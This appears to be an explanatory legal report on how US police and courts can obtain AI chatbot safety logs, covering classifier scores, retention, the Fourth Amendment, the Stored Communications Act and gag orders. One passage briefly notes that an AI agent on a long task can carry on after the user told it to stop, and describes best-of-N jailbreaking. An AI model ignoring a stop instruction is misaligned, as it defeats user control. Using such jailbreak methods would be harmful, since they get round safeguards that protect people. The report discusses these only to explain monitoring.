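# Government Access to the Safety Monitoring Logs of AI Conversations

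## What safety logs contain and why companies keep them

Companies that run AI chatbots check conversations for misuse, such as planning violence, committing fraud or sexually exploiting children. A safety log is any record kept for that purpose. It can contain the text of a conversation, the scores automated systems gave it, notes from staff who read it, and data about the account. Governments can demand these records. A company can also make a referral, which means reporting a user to the police or another body without receiving a demand.

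Several parties have a stake in the logs. The user is the person who types. The provider is the company that runs the AI system, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. A business customer, such as a bank or a software firm, pays to use the provider's model in its own product. It usually connects to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's users may never deal with the provider. Police want evidence of crimes, and intelligence agencies want information about foreign governments, spies and terrorists. Courts approve or refuse many of the government's demands for logs, and in private lawsuits they can also order a provider to keep or produce records.

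US law separates content, meaning what the user and the AI system wrote, from non-content records such as the user's name, payment details, times of use and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection). In its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) asks US authorities for a warrant before it releases content. For non-content records it accepts a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval.

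### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt a former manager, and asks when the office car park empties. The provider can link these messages to him through data it already holds. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), for example, lists name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, as well as the device, IP address, general location and time of each visit.

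Automated systems score each message as it arrives. A classifier is a model built to detect a particular kind of harm, and the classifier score is the number it gives a conversation for that category. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several classifiers at once alongside the main conversation, each a version of Claude prompted or trained to detect one type of violation. It also compares the hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Depending on the results, Anthropic can immediately add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or stop the answer altogether.

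If the system classifies the conversation as probably breaking the provider's rules, it attaches a flag. For business customers using its API, OpenAI by default generates "abuse monitoring logs" for all use, flagged or not. These may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and OpenAI describes the classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. The metadata label could matter later, because a classifier score reveals something about what a person wrote without containing any of the words. The same text may also be stored separately as application state, the data a product needs to work, such as a saved thread.

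Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud, stores less at this point. Its system looks for recurring signs of abuse, then selects a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review, by AI models first and by people where necessary. The automated review stores no text, but text meant for human reviewers goes into a separate store, which Microsoft divides by customer and region.

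OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, so one flag can lead a reviewer to read a user's earlier chats. The reviewer may find that the man with the car park question is writing a crime novel, and dismiss the flag. Otherwise, the reviewer finds a violation or passes the case up for closer study. Each decision adds a human judgment to the machine's score. The review itself may also be logged. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), which applies to its most capable models, the company records every instance of staff access in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or change.

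Most cases involve only the company and the user. In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. When it bans someone, it also closes their other accounts and tries to detect new ones, which would be hard to do without keeping some identifying details. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, and notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

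Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes a Florida case in which safety monitoring seems to have led to the arrest of a user who had treated Claude like a diary. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, a person then reviewed the chat, and the matter reached law enforcement. Anthropic has not confirmed the case, so this sequence rests on the arrest report.

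### Why providers want history

Checking messages one at a time will miss some misuse, however good the classifier. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing a page or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each request looks the same in either case, and the difference appears only in the pattern of requests.

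Their method, which Anthropic built for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, works in two stages. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcome. The model then takes hundreds of these summaries in one request and writes a report on the overall pattern, usually for a single user. The report includes a harm classification and pointers to representative interactions. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it suggests a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

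This creates a short, readable, machine-written account of what a person has been doing, which older monitoring did not produce. Anthropic's staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether harm was present. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the reports on patterns across interactions are harder to check because they contain more inference. Anthropic gives all summaries the same access controls as the original text, which limits who inside the company can read them, but the summaries remain just as informative to an outsider who obtains them lawfully.

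Companies also keep history to detect deliberate attacks spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic says that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion also show up only across many requests. For this reason, since June 2026 it has required temporary retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes much the same threat, with people probing safeguards repeatedly, coordinating across accounts, or disguising attacks as routine research. An AI system working on a long task can also go wrong gradually, for instance by carrying on after the user has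 told it to stop.

Conversation history also matters outside of attacks. A user may hint at violence in one conversation and ask an ordinary-looking question in another. To connect the two, OpenAI developed "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in tests spanning several conversations, the changes improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI wrote the tests and chose hard cases. The tests measure how well ChatGPT answers, not how well a company identifies dangerous people.

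The argument for keeping a history of requests is sound in principle, but there is less public evidence that it uncovers much misuse. In early 2025, Sumers and colleagues reported that the worst real-world behaviour they had found, apart from that of known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. They expected that to change as the technology matured. Companies may also be able to compare requests without staff reading them, since OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns without showing its staff the text.

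### How these logs differ from searches and email

A chat log often records one person thinking aloud at length, prompted by a machine's replies, whereas a search history holds short queries and a mailbox holds messages between people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary, citing questions about obtaining abortion pills, staying safe at a protest and leaving an abusive partner. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a similar view from Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. Both views are opinions rather than measured findings. EFF also likens chats to email and wants the same warrant rule for both, so the difference between chats and these other records is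 perhaps one of degree.

Because of how their products are designed, AI companies may also hold information they have inferred about a user, as well as what the user typed, whereas a search company would hand over a list of queries. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it keeps a running summary of what seems relevant. Users can switch memory off, but ChatGPT may still use context in limited ways for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

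AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, add the most to these logs. O'Shaughnessy pointed out that an agent connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. If someone asks an agent to find a landlord's last message, the agent may copy the landlord's words into the chat record, even though the landlord never used the service. OpenAI warns that disconnecting an app stops future access to its data but does not delete the conversations that already used it. A government could then find at the AI company some of the correspondence it might once have sought from the email company.

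A government will not be able to obtain everything that an agent can open. Abdalla reports that access depends on whether the company collects and keeps the data, and whether it can link them to a particular user. With business customers, the information needed to make that link is often split between two companies. Anthropic advises these customers to store an ID with each API call and to consider assigning IDs to their users, so that they can trace a violation to an individual. The provider may then hold text under a code while the customer holds the list that matches codes to names, and an investigator would need records from both companies.

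### What remains after the user deletes a chat

Deleting a conversation removes it from the user's screen at once. For personal accounts, what the company does with its own copies depends on the kind of record, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Record | After the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|
| Text of an ordinary chat | OpenAI and Anthropic delete it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons |
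| Text of a flagged chat | Anthropic keeps it for up to two years; OpenAI may keep content banned under its rules |
| Classifier scores of a flagged chat | Anthropic keeps them for up to seven years |
| Account data | Stay with the account; OpenAI may keep data on a banned account |
| Saved memories and separately saved files (ChatGPT) | Stay until the user deletes them too |
| Copies stripped of identity for training | Stay, if the user had allowed that use |

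As the table shows, Anthropic can keep a conversation's safety score for years after deleting the text. Someone who later had to answer for an old score might be unable to show that the conversation was fiction or a bad joke, because the company might no longer have it. An automated flag triggers the longer retention period, whether or not a reviewer agrees that the user broke a rule.

OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Courts can also order the company to keep chats longer than it normally would. In 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats because of a court order, VentureBeat reported.

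### The general archive and the flagged subset

A provider therefore holds two collections of text. The general archive contains everything users have not deleted, plus whatever the provider keeps briefly to look for patterns. It is vast, unsorted and mostly innocent, so an investigator needs a name, an account or a distinctive phrase to find anything in it. The flagged subset is already sorted, and each conversation in it comes with a suspected violation, often a score, and sometimes a summary of the user's conduct or a reviewer's finding.

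Some tools also rank people. Microsoft offers business customers a feature that combines the results for all categories of harm into one weighted abuse score per user. Customers can keep the output, which includes a list of "potentially abusive users", in their own database. The list is a sensible starting point for a company trying to stop fraud on its service, but it would also give an agency looking for suspects a ready-made list of people selected by a prediction. OpenAI says its own systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", which is why it has people review the flags.

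Providers say that flagging limits which conversations people can read. Microsoft's reviewers can open only text that the system has flagged or linked to a pattern of abuse, and they must retrieve each request individually, with a manager's approval. In child-safety cases, OpenAI involves its internal experts only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. But people also read parts of the general archive for other reasons. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes outside workers who review anonymised conversations to evaluate OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledges that these workers may still see some sensitive information.

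### What a provider or a judge has to decide

When a demand arrives, the provider, and the judge if the matter reaches one, must work out which law covers each record and whether a score or a machine-written summary counts as content. They must check whether the demand names an account, as OpenAI's policy requires, or gives the text of a prompt and seeks the identity of its writer, which is called a reverse prompt search. They also need to know whether the records still exist, whether anything links them to a real person, and how much they reveal about other people, such as those whose emails an agent has read. Someone must decide whether the company may tell the user and, if the demand comes from abroad, whether that government's order binds the company. Before any demand arrives, the provider must decide when to report a user without being asked, how long to keep a flagged conversation,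 and whether to build the system so that the provider's own staff cannot read what it stores.

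## Working out which US law protects a conversation with an AI

Two sources of US law can protect a chatbot conversation from a government demand. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police investigating a crime usually need a warrant. A judge may issue one only on probable cause (a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime), and it must describe what the police may look for. The Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 statute, limits when companies may disclose stored communications and sets out how the government can compel disclosure. Unlike the Fourth Amendment, which restrains only the government, the SCA also restrains companies, so it also matters when a provider wants to volunteer a conversation or a private litigant asks for one.

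The Supreme Court has not decided how either applies to chatbots, so providers and judges have to reason from cases about other records.

### Bank slips, phone numbers and email

The main obstacle to constitutional protection is the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person generally has no constitutional privacy claim in information voluntarily given to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and so took the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave every chatbot conversation without constitutional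 protection, because the user types it to a company.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee declined to apply this rule to email. It held that the government needs a warrant to make an internet provider hand over the contents of a customer's email. The judges compared email to letters and phone calls, which stay private even though the carrier could open or overhear them. They treated email differently from bank records because people put far more into email than simple business information, and because the email company was only a go-between, whereas Miller's bank was the intended recipient of his cheques. But the judges thought customers might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider told them it would audit, inspect and monitor their email, which matters for the safety monitoring of AI conversations.

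*Warshak* binds only the courts in those four states, but its influence is much wider. Pfefferkorn writes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that, since the ruling, technology companies have as standard required a warrant before giving the government content.

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had required a phone company to turn over seven days of a suspect's cell-site records, which show roughly where a phone was each time it connected to the network. The Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that a log of someone's movements reveals far more than a bank slip does, and that phone users do not share it in any meaningful sense because they can hardly avoid generating it. The Court called its decision narrow and did not decide whether police could obtain records for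 a shorter period without a warrant.

### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question of shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google had the data from Location History, an optional feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. It first gave the police anonymised data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, then three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who was later charged with the robbery. The government argued that it had not needed a warrant.

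Six justices disagreed and held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion had five votes, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes, so lower courts have to follow its reasoning as well as its result. The five were Kagan, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson.

The government's main argument was that two hours of data reveal too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum level of intrusion. In the Court's leading wiretap case, *Katz v. United States* (1967), the police had recorded only 18 minutes of calls. A short time window also limits the police less than it seems to when they can choose, with hindsight, which hours to take from a database that covers everything.

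The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that people have to carry phones but do not have to switch on Location History, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan pointed out that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but had not said how often or how precisely it would track them. She also objected more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email through Gmail or uploading a photo. If each opt-in counted as giving up privacy, the protection in *Carpenter* would cover a switched-on phone but nothing people do with it. She therefore rejected what she called an "app-by-app, feature-by-feature" approach.

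Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He would drop the reasonable-expectations test and the third-party doctrine that grew out of it, and rely on the text of the amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". He concluded that Location History was one of Chatrie's effects, meaning his personal property. Google's terms described it as the user's information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it. In Gorsuch's view, Google's right to store the data and use it for some purposes did not change this, just as a driver who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car.

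The other two dissenters only partly supported Justice Samuel Alito's dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the part arguing that the Court should not have taken the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not dispute *Carpenter*, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Alito stressed that the data covered two hours rather than a week or more, that they centred on a public place, and that Location History was optional.

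The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court, which must decide whether each of the three steps had probable cause and a specific enough description. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed, because the police chose which users to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The police first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

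### Whether the ruling covers what people type

The best evidence that chats are protected is Kagan's comparison of Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably views as his own even when they are stored on Google's servers. A saved chat seems to belong on that list, since the user can reopen, continue and delete it. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that the comparison is dicta, a remark the Court did not need to decide the case. Lower courts may follow it but do not have to.

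Before *Chatrie* was decided, lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* argued for protecting AI chats. They said chats can be more sensitive than location records because people use them to think through medical, philosophical and romantic questions. A stored history also lets police easily look back over months of someone's thoughts. *Carpenter* already supported much of this argument, and *Chatrie* ruled out the likely objections that nobody has to use a chatbot and that one conversation is too little to matter. Gorsuch's property approach would probably also protect chats that users control.

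The first argument against protection is that the Court's holding is narrow and concerns cell-phone location. Alito wrote that Google search histories fall squarely within the third-party doctrine and that the decision does not on its face change this. A prompt is a lot like a search query. But in a passage no other justice joined, Alito also warned that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance", so both sides can use his dissent. State courts had already split over whether police need a warrant to demand the names of people who searched for particular words. According to Paul Weiss, Colorado's highest court required one in 2023, while Pennsylvania's did not in 2025.

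A more difficult objection, though weaker than it looks, is that the provider is the recipient. The judges in *Warshak* relied on the fact that someone who sends an email is writing to another person through the email company, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT is writing to a system that OpenAI runs. In *Chatrie*, Kagan called location data "not truly shared", because phone users do not hand it over in order to have another company read it. A prosecutor could reply that chatbot users do hand over their messages for a company to read, because the chatbot could not answer otherwise.

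Location History users also wanted Google to use their data, for commute updates and recommendations, but the Court still held that they had not shared it. A user can want software to process a message without wanting the company's staff to read it.

Safety monitoring makes the objection stronger, because staff do read some messages. The reasoning in *Miller* rested partly on exposure to employees, and providers tell their users that people may review flagged chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about outside companies reading their chats. In August 2026, OpenAI defended a different privacy suit by arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).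 A prosecutor could quote that argument against a user in a criminal case.

A federal judge in New York has used the language of the third-party doctrine about ChatGPT. The National Law Review reports that on 5 January 2026, Judge Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give news organisations and other copyright plaintiffs 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. He contrasted ChatGPT users with people whose calls had been wiretapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. But he was weighing privacy against relevance in a civil case and did not have to decide what police need to obtain chat logs.

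General warnings in terms of service are probably not enough to remove protection after *Chatrie*. Alito noted that Google had told users it could share their location with law enforcement, and the majority still found a search. The gap in *Warshak* is a greater concern, because AI providers go beyond general warnings and announce that they actively monitor conversations. A chat that a reviewer has read after a flag is therefore harder to protect than one that only software has processed. The Perkins Coie panel saw a similar weakness when a user uses plug-ins or several layers of AI agents, since more companies may have access to the text.

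On balance, a court that takes the majority's reasoning seriously should require a warrant for an ordinary consumer chat, though some courts may not. Pfefferkorn notes that many lower courts read the Supreme Court's 2018 decision narrowly in cases about other technologies, and expects years of litigation over how the new decision applies to AI.

Even a user who wins this argument may gain little in a criminal trial. Under the good-faith exception, courts can admit evidence that police obtained by reasonably relying on a defective warrant. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie himself will lose on this ground. The user's best protection may therefore be a provider that examines the demand before handing anything over.

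### Whether a chatbot fits the Stored Communications Act

The SCA covers two types of service. An electronic communication service (ECS) gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. The trial court in *Hately v. Watts* set out both definitions, though an appeals court later reversed its narrow reading of the statute. Email is the usual example of an ECS and online file storage is the usual example of an RCS, but one company can provide both.

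If a provider falls within either definition, the SCA forbids it to knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications, with some exceptions. "Contents" includes any information concerning the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, Congress gave contents more protection than account records because it saw a greater privacy interest in them. A provider outside both definitions has no duties under the SCA, so its users would have to rely on the Constitution, other laws and the company's promises.

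*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes rewriting the statute. Stephanie Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado ran Google's handling of law enforcement demands for 13 years. Pfefferkorn quotes their argument that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant". Pell and Salgado base this on the statute's legislative history, which they also cite to argue that AI companies are at least remote computing service (RCS) providers.

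Pfefferkorn also argues by analogy to web browsing. When someone visits a website, their browser and a server exchange information, with no person at the server's end. Courts have treated these exchanges as electronic communications for over 20 years. They have disagreed more about what counts as the contents of a communication, but search queries and text typed into web forms have qualified. On this view, both a prompt and the chatbot's reply are contents.

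This shows that a chat is a communication, but not that the chatbot company is the kind of provider Congress meant to cover. In 2005 a federal judge in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become an ECS provider just by letting customers send it information through its website, because it used the internet to sell flights and did not sell the ability to communicate. A chatbot company could face the same objection, since its users are not writing to one another.

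The RCS definition seems a better fit. A user sends text to a remote computer, which processes it and returns the result, and that processing is the product. But the RCS rules protect only material that a company holds solely to provide storage or processing, and only if the company is not authorised to access the contents to provide other services. A provider that trains models on chats, with the user's permission, may not meet these conditions. Safety monitoring is easier to defend as part of running the service, but a court could disagree.

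In July 2024, a California appeals court took a strict view of platforms that use their customers' content. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the decision would upset a decades-old understanding of the law. The California Supreme Court later agreed to review the case, so anyone relying on the 2024 ruling would need to check its current status. The appeals court's reasoning would be a serious problem for AI companies, which have more uses for their customers' text than most companies do.

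### What the government's own warrants suggest

Federal investigators have acted as if the Stored Communications Act (SCA) applies. In a 2025 warrant application to identify a ChatGPT user from known prompts, a Homeland Security Investigations agent cited the SCA's definitions and its sections on compelled disclosure. Those sections cover contents held by an electronic communication service, contents held by a remote computing service, and customer records. The agent did not say which type of service OpenAI was.

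Pfefferkorn suggests treating this as a concession that the SCA covers AI companies, but cautions that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard application for email without consulting anyone senior in Washington. The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. That warrant is sealed, so the law it relied on is unknown. The two cases are decent evidence of what investigators do, but neither required a judge to hear argument about the definitions.

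Even if the SCA applies, its text does not always require a warrant. Under the original rules, the government can use a subpoena to obtain communications that a provider has stored for more than 180 days (McCutcheon 2024). Pell and Salgado add that, on some readings, content the user has already opened also falls outside the warrant requirement. Chatbot users normally read a reply within seconds, so those readings would exclude most replies. For email, the constitutional reasoning in *Warshak* and company policies have filled these gaps in practice.

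Pell and Salgado would replace the exceptions with one warrant rule for all content and add a definition of "processing services" that suits modern systems. They would also let courts exclude evidence obtained in violation of certain provisions, which the SCA does not currently allow. For chatbot users, the new definition would probably be the most useful change, because the warrant rule protects only users whose provider the statute covers.

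Beyond police demands, the SCA's definitions also shape Section 702, the foreign intelligence power, and the CLOUD Act, which deals with access to data across borders (Pervaiz, 2026, *The Stored Communications Act at 40*). If a company establishes that the SCA covers it, the same classification may help to bring it within those laws.

### The ruling of 3 December 2026

The most direct ruling on the question so far went against OpenAI. In lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, the company cited the SCA as one reason to keep ChatGPT logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal trial court for Northern California, found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered most of the logs released on 8 December but exempted conversations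 about weapons and explosives.

The finding is narrow because it concerns whether OpenAI met its burden of giving specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's general right of access to court records. A judge can rule that a party has not met its burden because it argued a point badly or briefly, without deciding that the party is wrong on that point. Besides the SCA, OpenAI cited Canadian privacy law and a continuing police investigation, and Corley rejected those arguments too.

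The setting also matters because a sealing order determines what the public may read in a court's files. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), from a copyright case against Anthropic, likewise starts from the public's right to know what happens in its courts. The SCA mainly controls what a provider may disclose, so it is an awkward basis for sealing a court file that already contains the logs. Corley had no police request before her, so she did not have to decide whether police would need a warrant.

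A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. An appeals court could settle the question for the states it covers. Until then, lawyers will probably cite Corley's finding as persuasive authority, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the district.

If other courts went further and held that the SCA does not cover chatbots, the effect on police might be modest, because the Fourth Amendment would still constrain them. Private litigants would gain more. The SCA has no general exception for civil subpoenas, so a provider it covers can refuse to hand over a customer's messages in someone else's lawsuit. A provider outside the statute could not refuse on that ground, and the SCA would not stop it from volunteering conversations to the government.

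### Scores, summaries and reviewers' notes

Suppose police ask about the man who told a chatbot that he wanted to hurt a former manager. Besides his messages, the provider may have material he didn't write, including a violence score of 0.94, a machine-written summary of his recent chats, and a note from a reviewer who judged the threat credible. A court could treat this material as the contents of his communications, as records about his account, or as the company's own papers.

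The user has a good argument that safety logs are contents under the SCA, which defines contents to include information about the substance of a communication. A summary of the conversation plainly fits that definition, and so does a note that quotes the user. A high violence score reveals less, but the police could still infer from it roughly what the conversation was about. If the score counted as an ordinary account record, the government could learn the subject of a private conversation without meeting the standard for reading it.

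The best precedent for treating a safety score as record information rather than contents is *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), from the federal appeals court that covers California. The court held that "contents" means the message a person intended to convey, and excludes record information about the message's characteristics. The case concerned web addresses and user IDs that browsers send automatically. A provider or prosecutor could argue that a score is likewise only a characteristic of a message. The comparison is not very convincing, because software can produce a violence score only by analysing what the message means, but OpenAI's description of classifier outputs as metadata would help anyone making that argument.

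The Constitution can protect a record even if a company created it. In *Carpenter*, the Court protected cell-site records even though phone companies generated them for their own purposes and most customers did not know they existed. In *Chatrie*, Kagan found an even stronger privacy interest in Location History because people used it as a personal journal, which nobody does with a classifier score.

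Justice Alito argued in his dissent that Google had given the police a spreadsheet made from its Location History files, not the files themselves, and that Chatrie did not own historical facts about his movements. He compared this to police asking the proofreader of a private memoir whether the author had been at the crime scene. No other justice joined that part of his dissent, and the majority treated obtaining the data as a search. A provider therefore probably cannot remove a conversation's protection by summarising it before handing it over.

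However, a score or a judgment is further removed from the user than a spreadsheet of locations. "This user is probably dangerous" is the company's opinion, much like a bank's internal fraud rating, and a customer would struggle to claim a privacy interest in such a rating under *Miller*. Gorsuch's approach would not help much either, because safety scores hardly look like the user's property. Users cannot normally edit or delete them, and Anthropic may keep them for years after the chat itself is gone.

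The most sensible test is whether the record would reveal what the person said. Under that test, summaries and quotations need the same protection as the conversation, and scores for specific types of harm probably do too, but a log of which employee opened a file and when does not. Courts have not adopted this test for safety logs, so for now each provider has to choose its own position. Requiring a warrant before releasing anything derived from the text is safer for users and leaves the question open for a judge to decide. Providers also need to keep scores out of the account data they routinely release under subpoena, or they may accidentally concede that a subpoena is enough to obtain them.

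| Type of record | Likely protection | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses in a consumer's saved chats | Warrant under the Fourth Amendment; the SCA may also apply | No Supreme Court ruling on chats; the reasoning of June 2026 favours protection, but SCA coverage is disputed |
| Flagged chats that staff have read | Probably a warrant, though the third-party argument is stronger | Unsettled |
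| Text that passes through plug-ins or several AI agents | Possibly a warrant, depending on who has access | Unsettled |
| Machine-written summaries, and notes that quote the user | Probably the same as the chat itself | Unsettled; the SCA's definition of contents favours protection |
| Classifier scores | Arguably contents; a court could treat them as account records | Unsettled |
| Reviewers' conclusions that reveal nothing the user said | Probably account records or the company's own papers, with weaker protection | Unsettled |
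| Logs of staff access | Probably the company's own papers | Little tested, but the user's claim is weak |
| Name and payment details | Usually no warrant | Largely settled by *Miller* and *Smith* |
| Cell-phone location history, if the provider holds any | Warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies | The U.S. Supreme Court settled that obtaining it is a search, but not what a valid geofence warrant requires |

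## Answering a demand for a named user's records

Investigators who know whose account they want can use four legal instruments to get records from a US provider. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) sets out which records each one covers, and providers follow its scheme in practice, although courts have not settled whether the statute covers chatbots. A court order requires the government to show more than a subpoena does and gives it more of the account, and a search warrant requires and provides more still. The fourth instrument, the national security letter (NSL), gives the government very little but doesn't need a judge's approval.

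| Instrument | Who issues it | What the government must show | What it reaches | Whether the user is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor acting for a grand jury, an authorised agency, or a court | Relevance to an investigation or case | Name, address, times of use, IP addresses, payment details | The government need not tell the user; the provider may, unless a judge forbids it |
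| Court order under 18 U.S.C. 2703(d) | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | The same, plus other non-content account records | As for a subpoena |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, and a specific description of what to search for | Content, and all of the above | As for a subpoena |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | The official's own certification that the records are relevant to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation | Name, address and length of service | Usually not, because the FBI can forbid it |

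The government can use a subpoena to learn who a chatbot user is and when he was online, but not what he asked. With a 2703(d) order, it can also get records such as detailed activity logs. Police in *Carpenter* used orders of this kind to obtain cell-site records, and the Supreme Court held that the standard for issuing them was too low for such revealing data. A provider could argue the same about any account record that discloses a lot about a person's life, even if it contains none of his words.

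The SCA's older wording would let investigators obtain some stored content without a warrant, but large providers insist on one. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* says the company applies *Warshak*, the 2010 email ruling, and rejects any demand for content not supported by probable cause.

The FBI cannot use a national security letter (NSL) to obtain a conversation or to investigate an ordinary crime. To read conversations in a national security case, the government needs a warrant or an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which includes Section 702.

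### Gag orders

The government rarely has to tell the user about these demands, so he will usually find out only if the provider tells him. A gag order, also called a secrecy or nondisclosure order, bars the provider from doing so. Under section 2705 of the SCA, a judge can impose one after finding reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, lead to witness intimidation, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation.

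In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 1,823 secrecy orders, which accompanied 32% of the US demands it received. Federal authorities obtained 1,473 of them. Microsoft has challenged such orders in court and wants Congress to require that they be narrow and temporary. About two-thirds of the US demands came without a secrecy order, so these orders alone can't explain why a provider never notifies any user.

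With an NSL, the FBI imposes the gag itself by certifying that disclosure could endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The provider can make the FBI defend the gag in court, and the FBI must periodically review whether it is still necessary. Recipients of FISA orders may never disclose that a particular order exists.

Microsoft and OpenAI promise to notify the user when a gag order expires. By then the government has the records, so the user can challenge their use in court but can no longer stop the disclosure.

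### Grounds for objecting

Many objections are simple. Microsoft may reject a demand because it is unsigned, has the wrong dates, names the wrong company, exceeds the agency's authority, or seeks a type of data that this kind of demand does not cover. It may also ask the agency to narrow a demand it finds too broad. If that fails, a provider can ask a judge to quash (cancel) or modify the demand. The SCA expressly allows this for a 2703(d) order that seeks an unusually large volume of records or would impose an undue burden.

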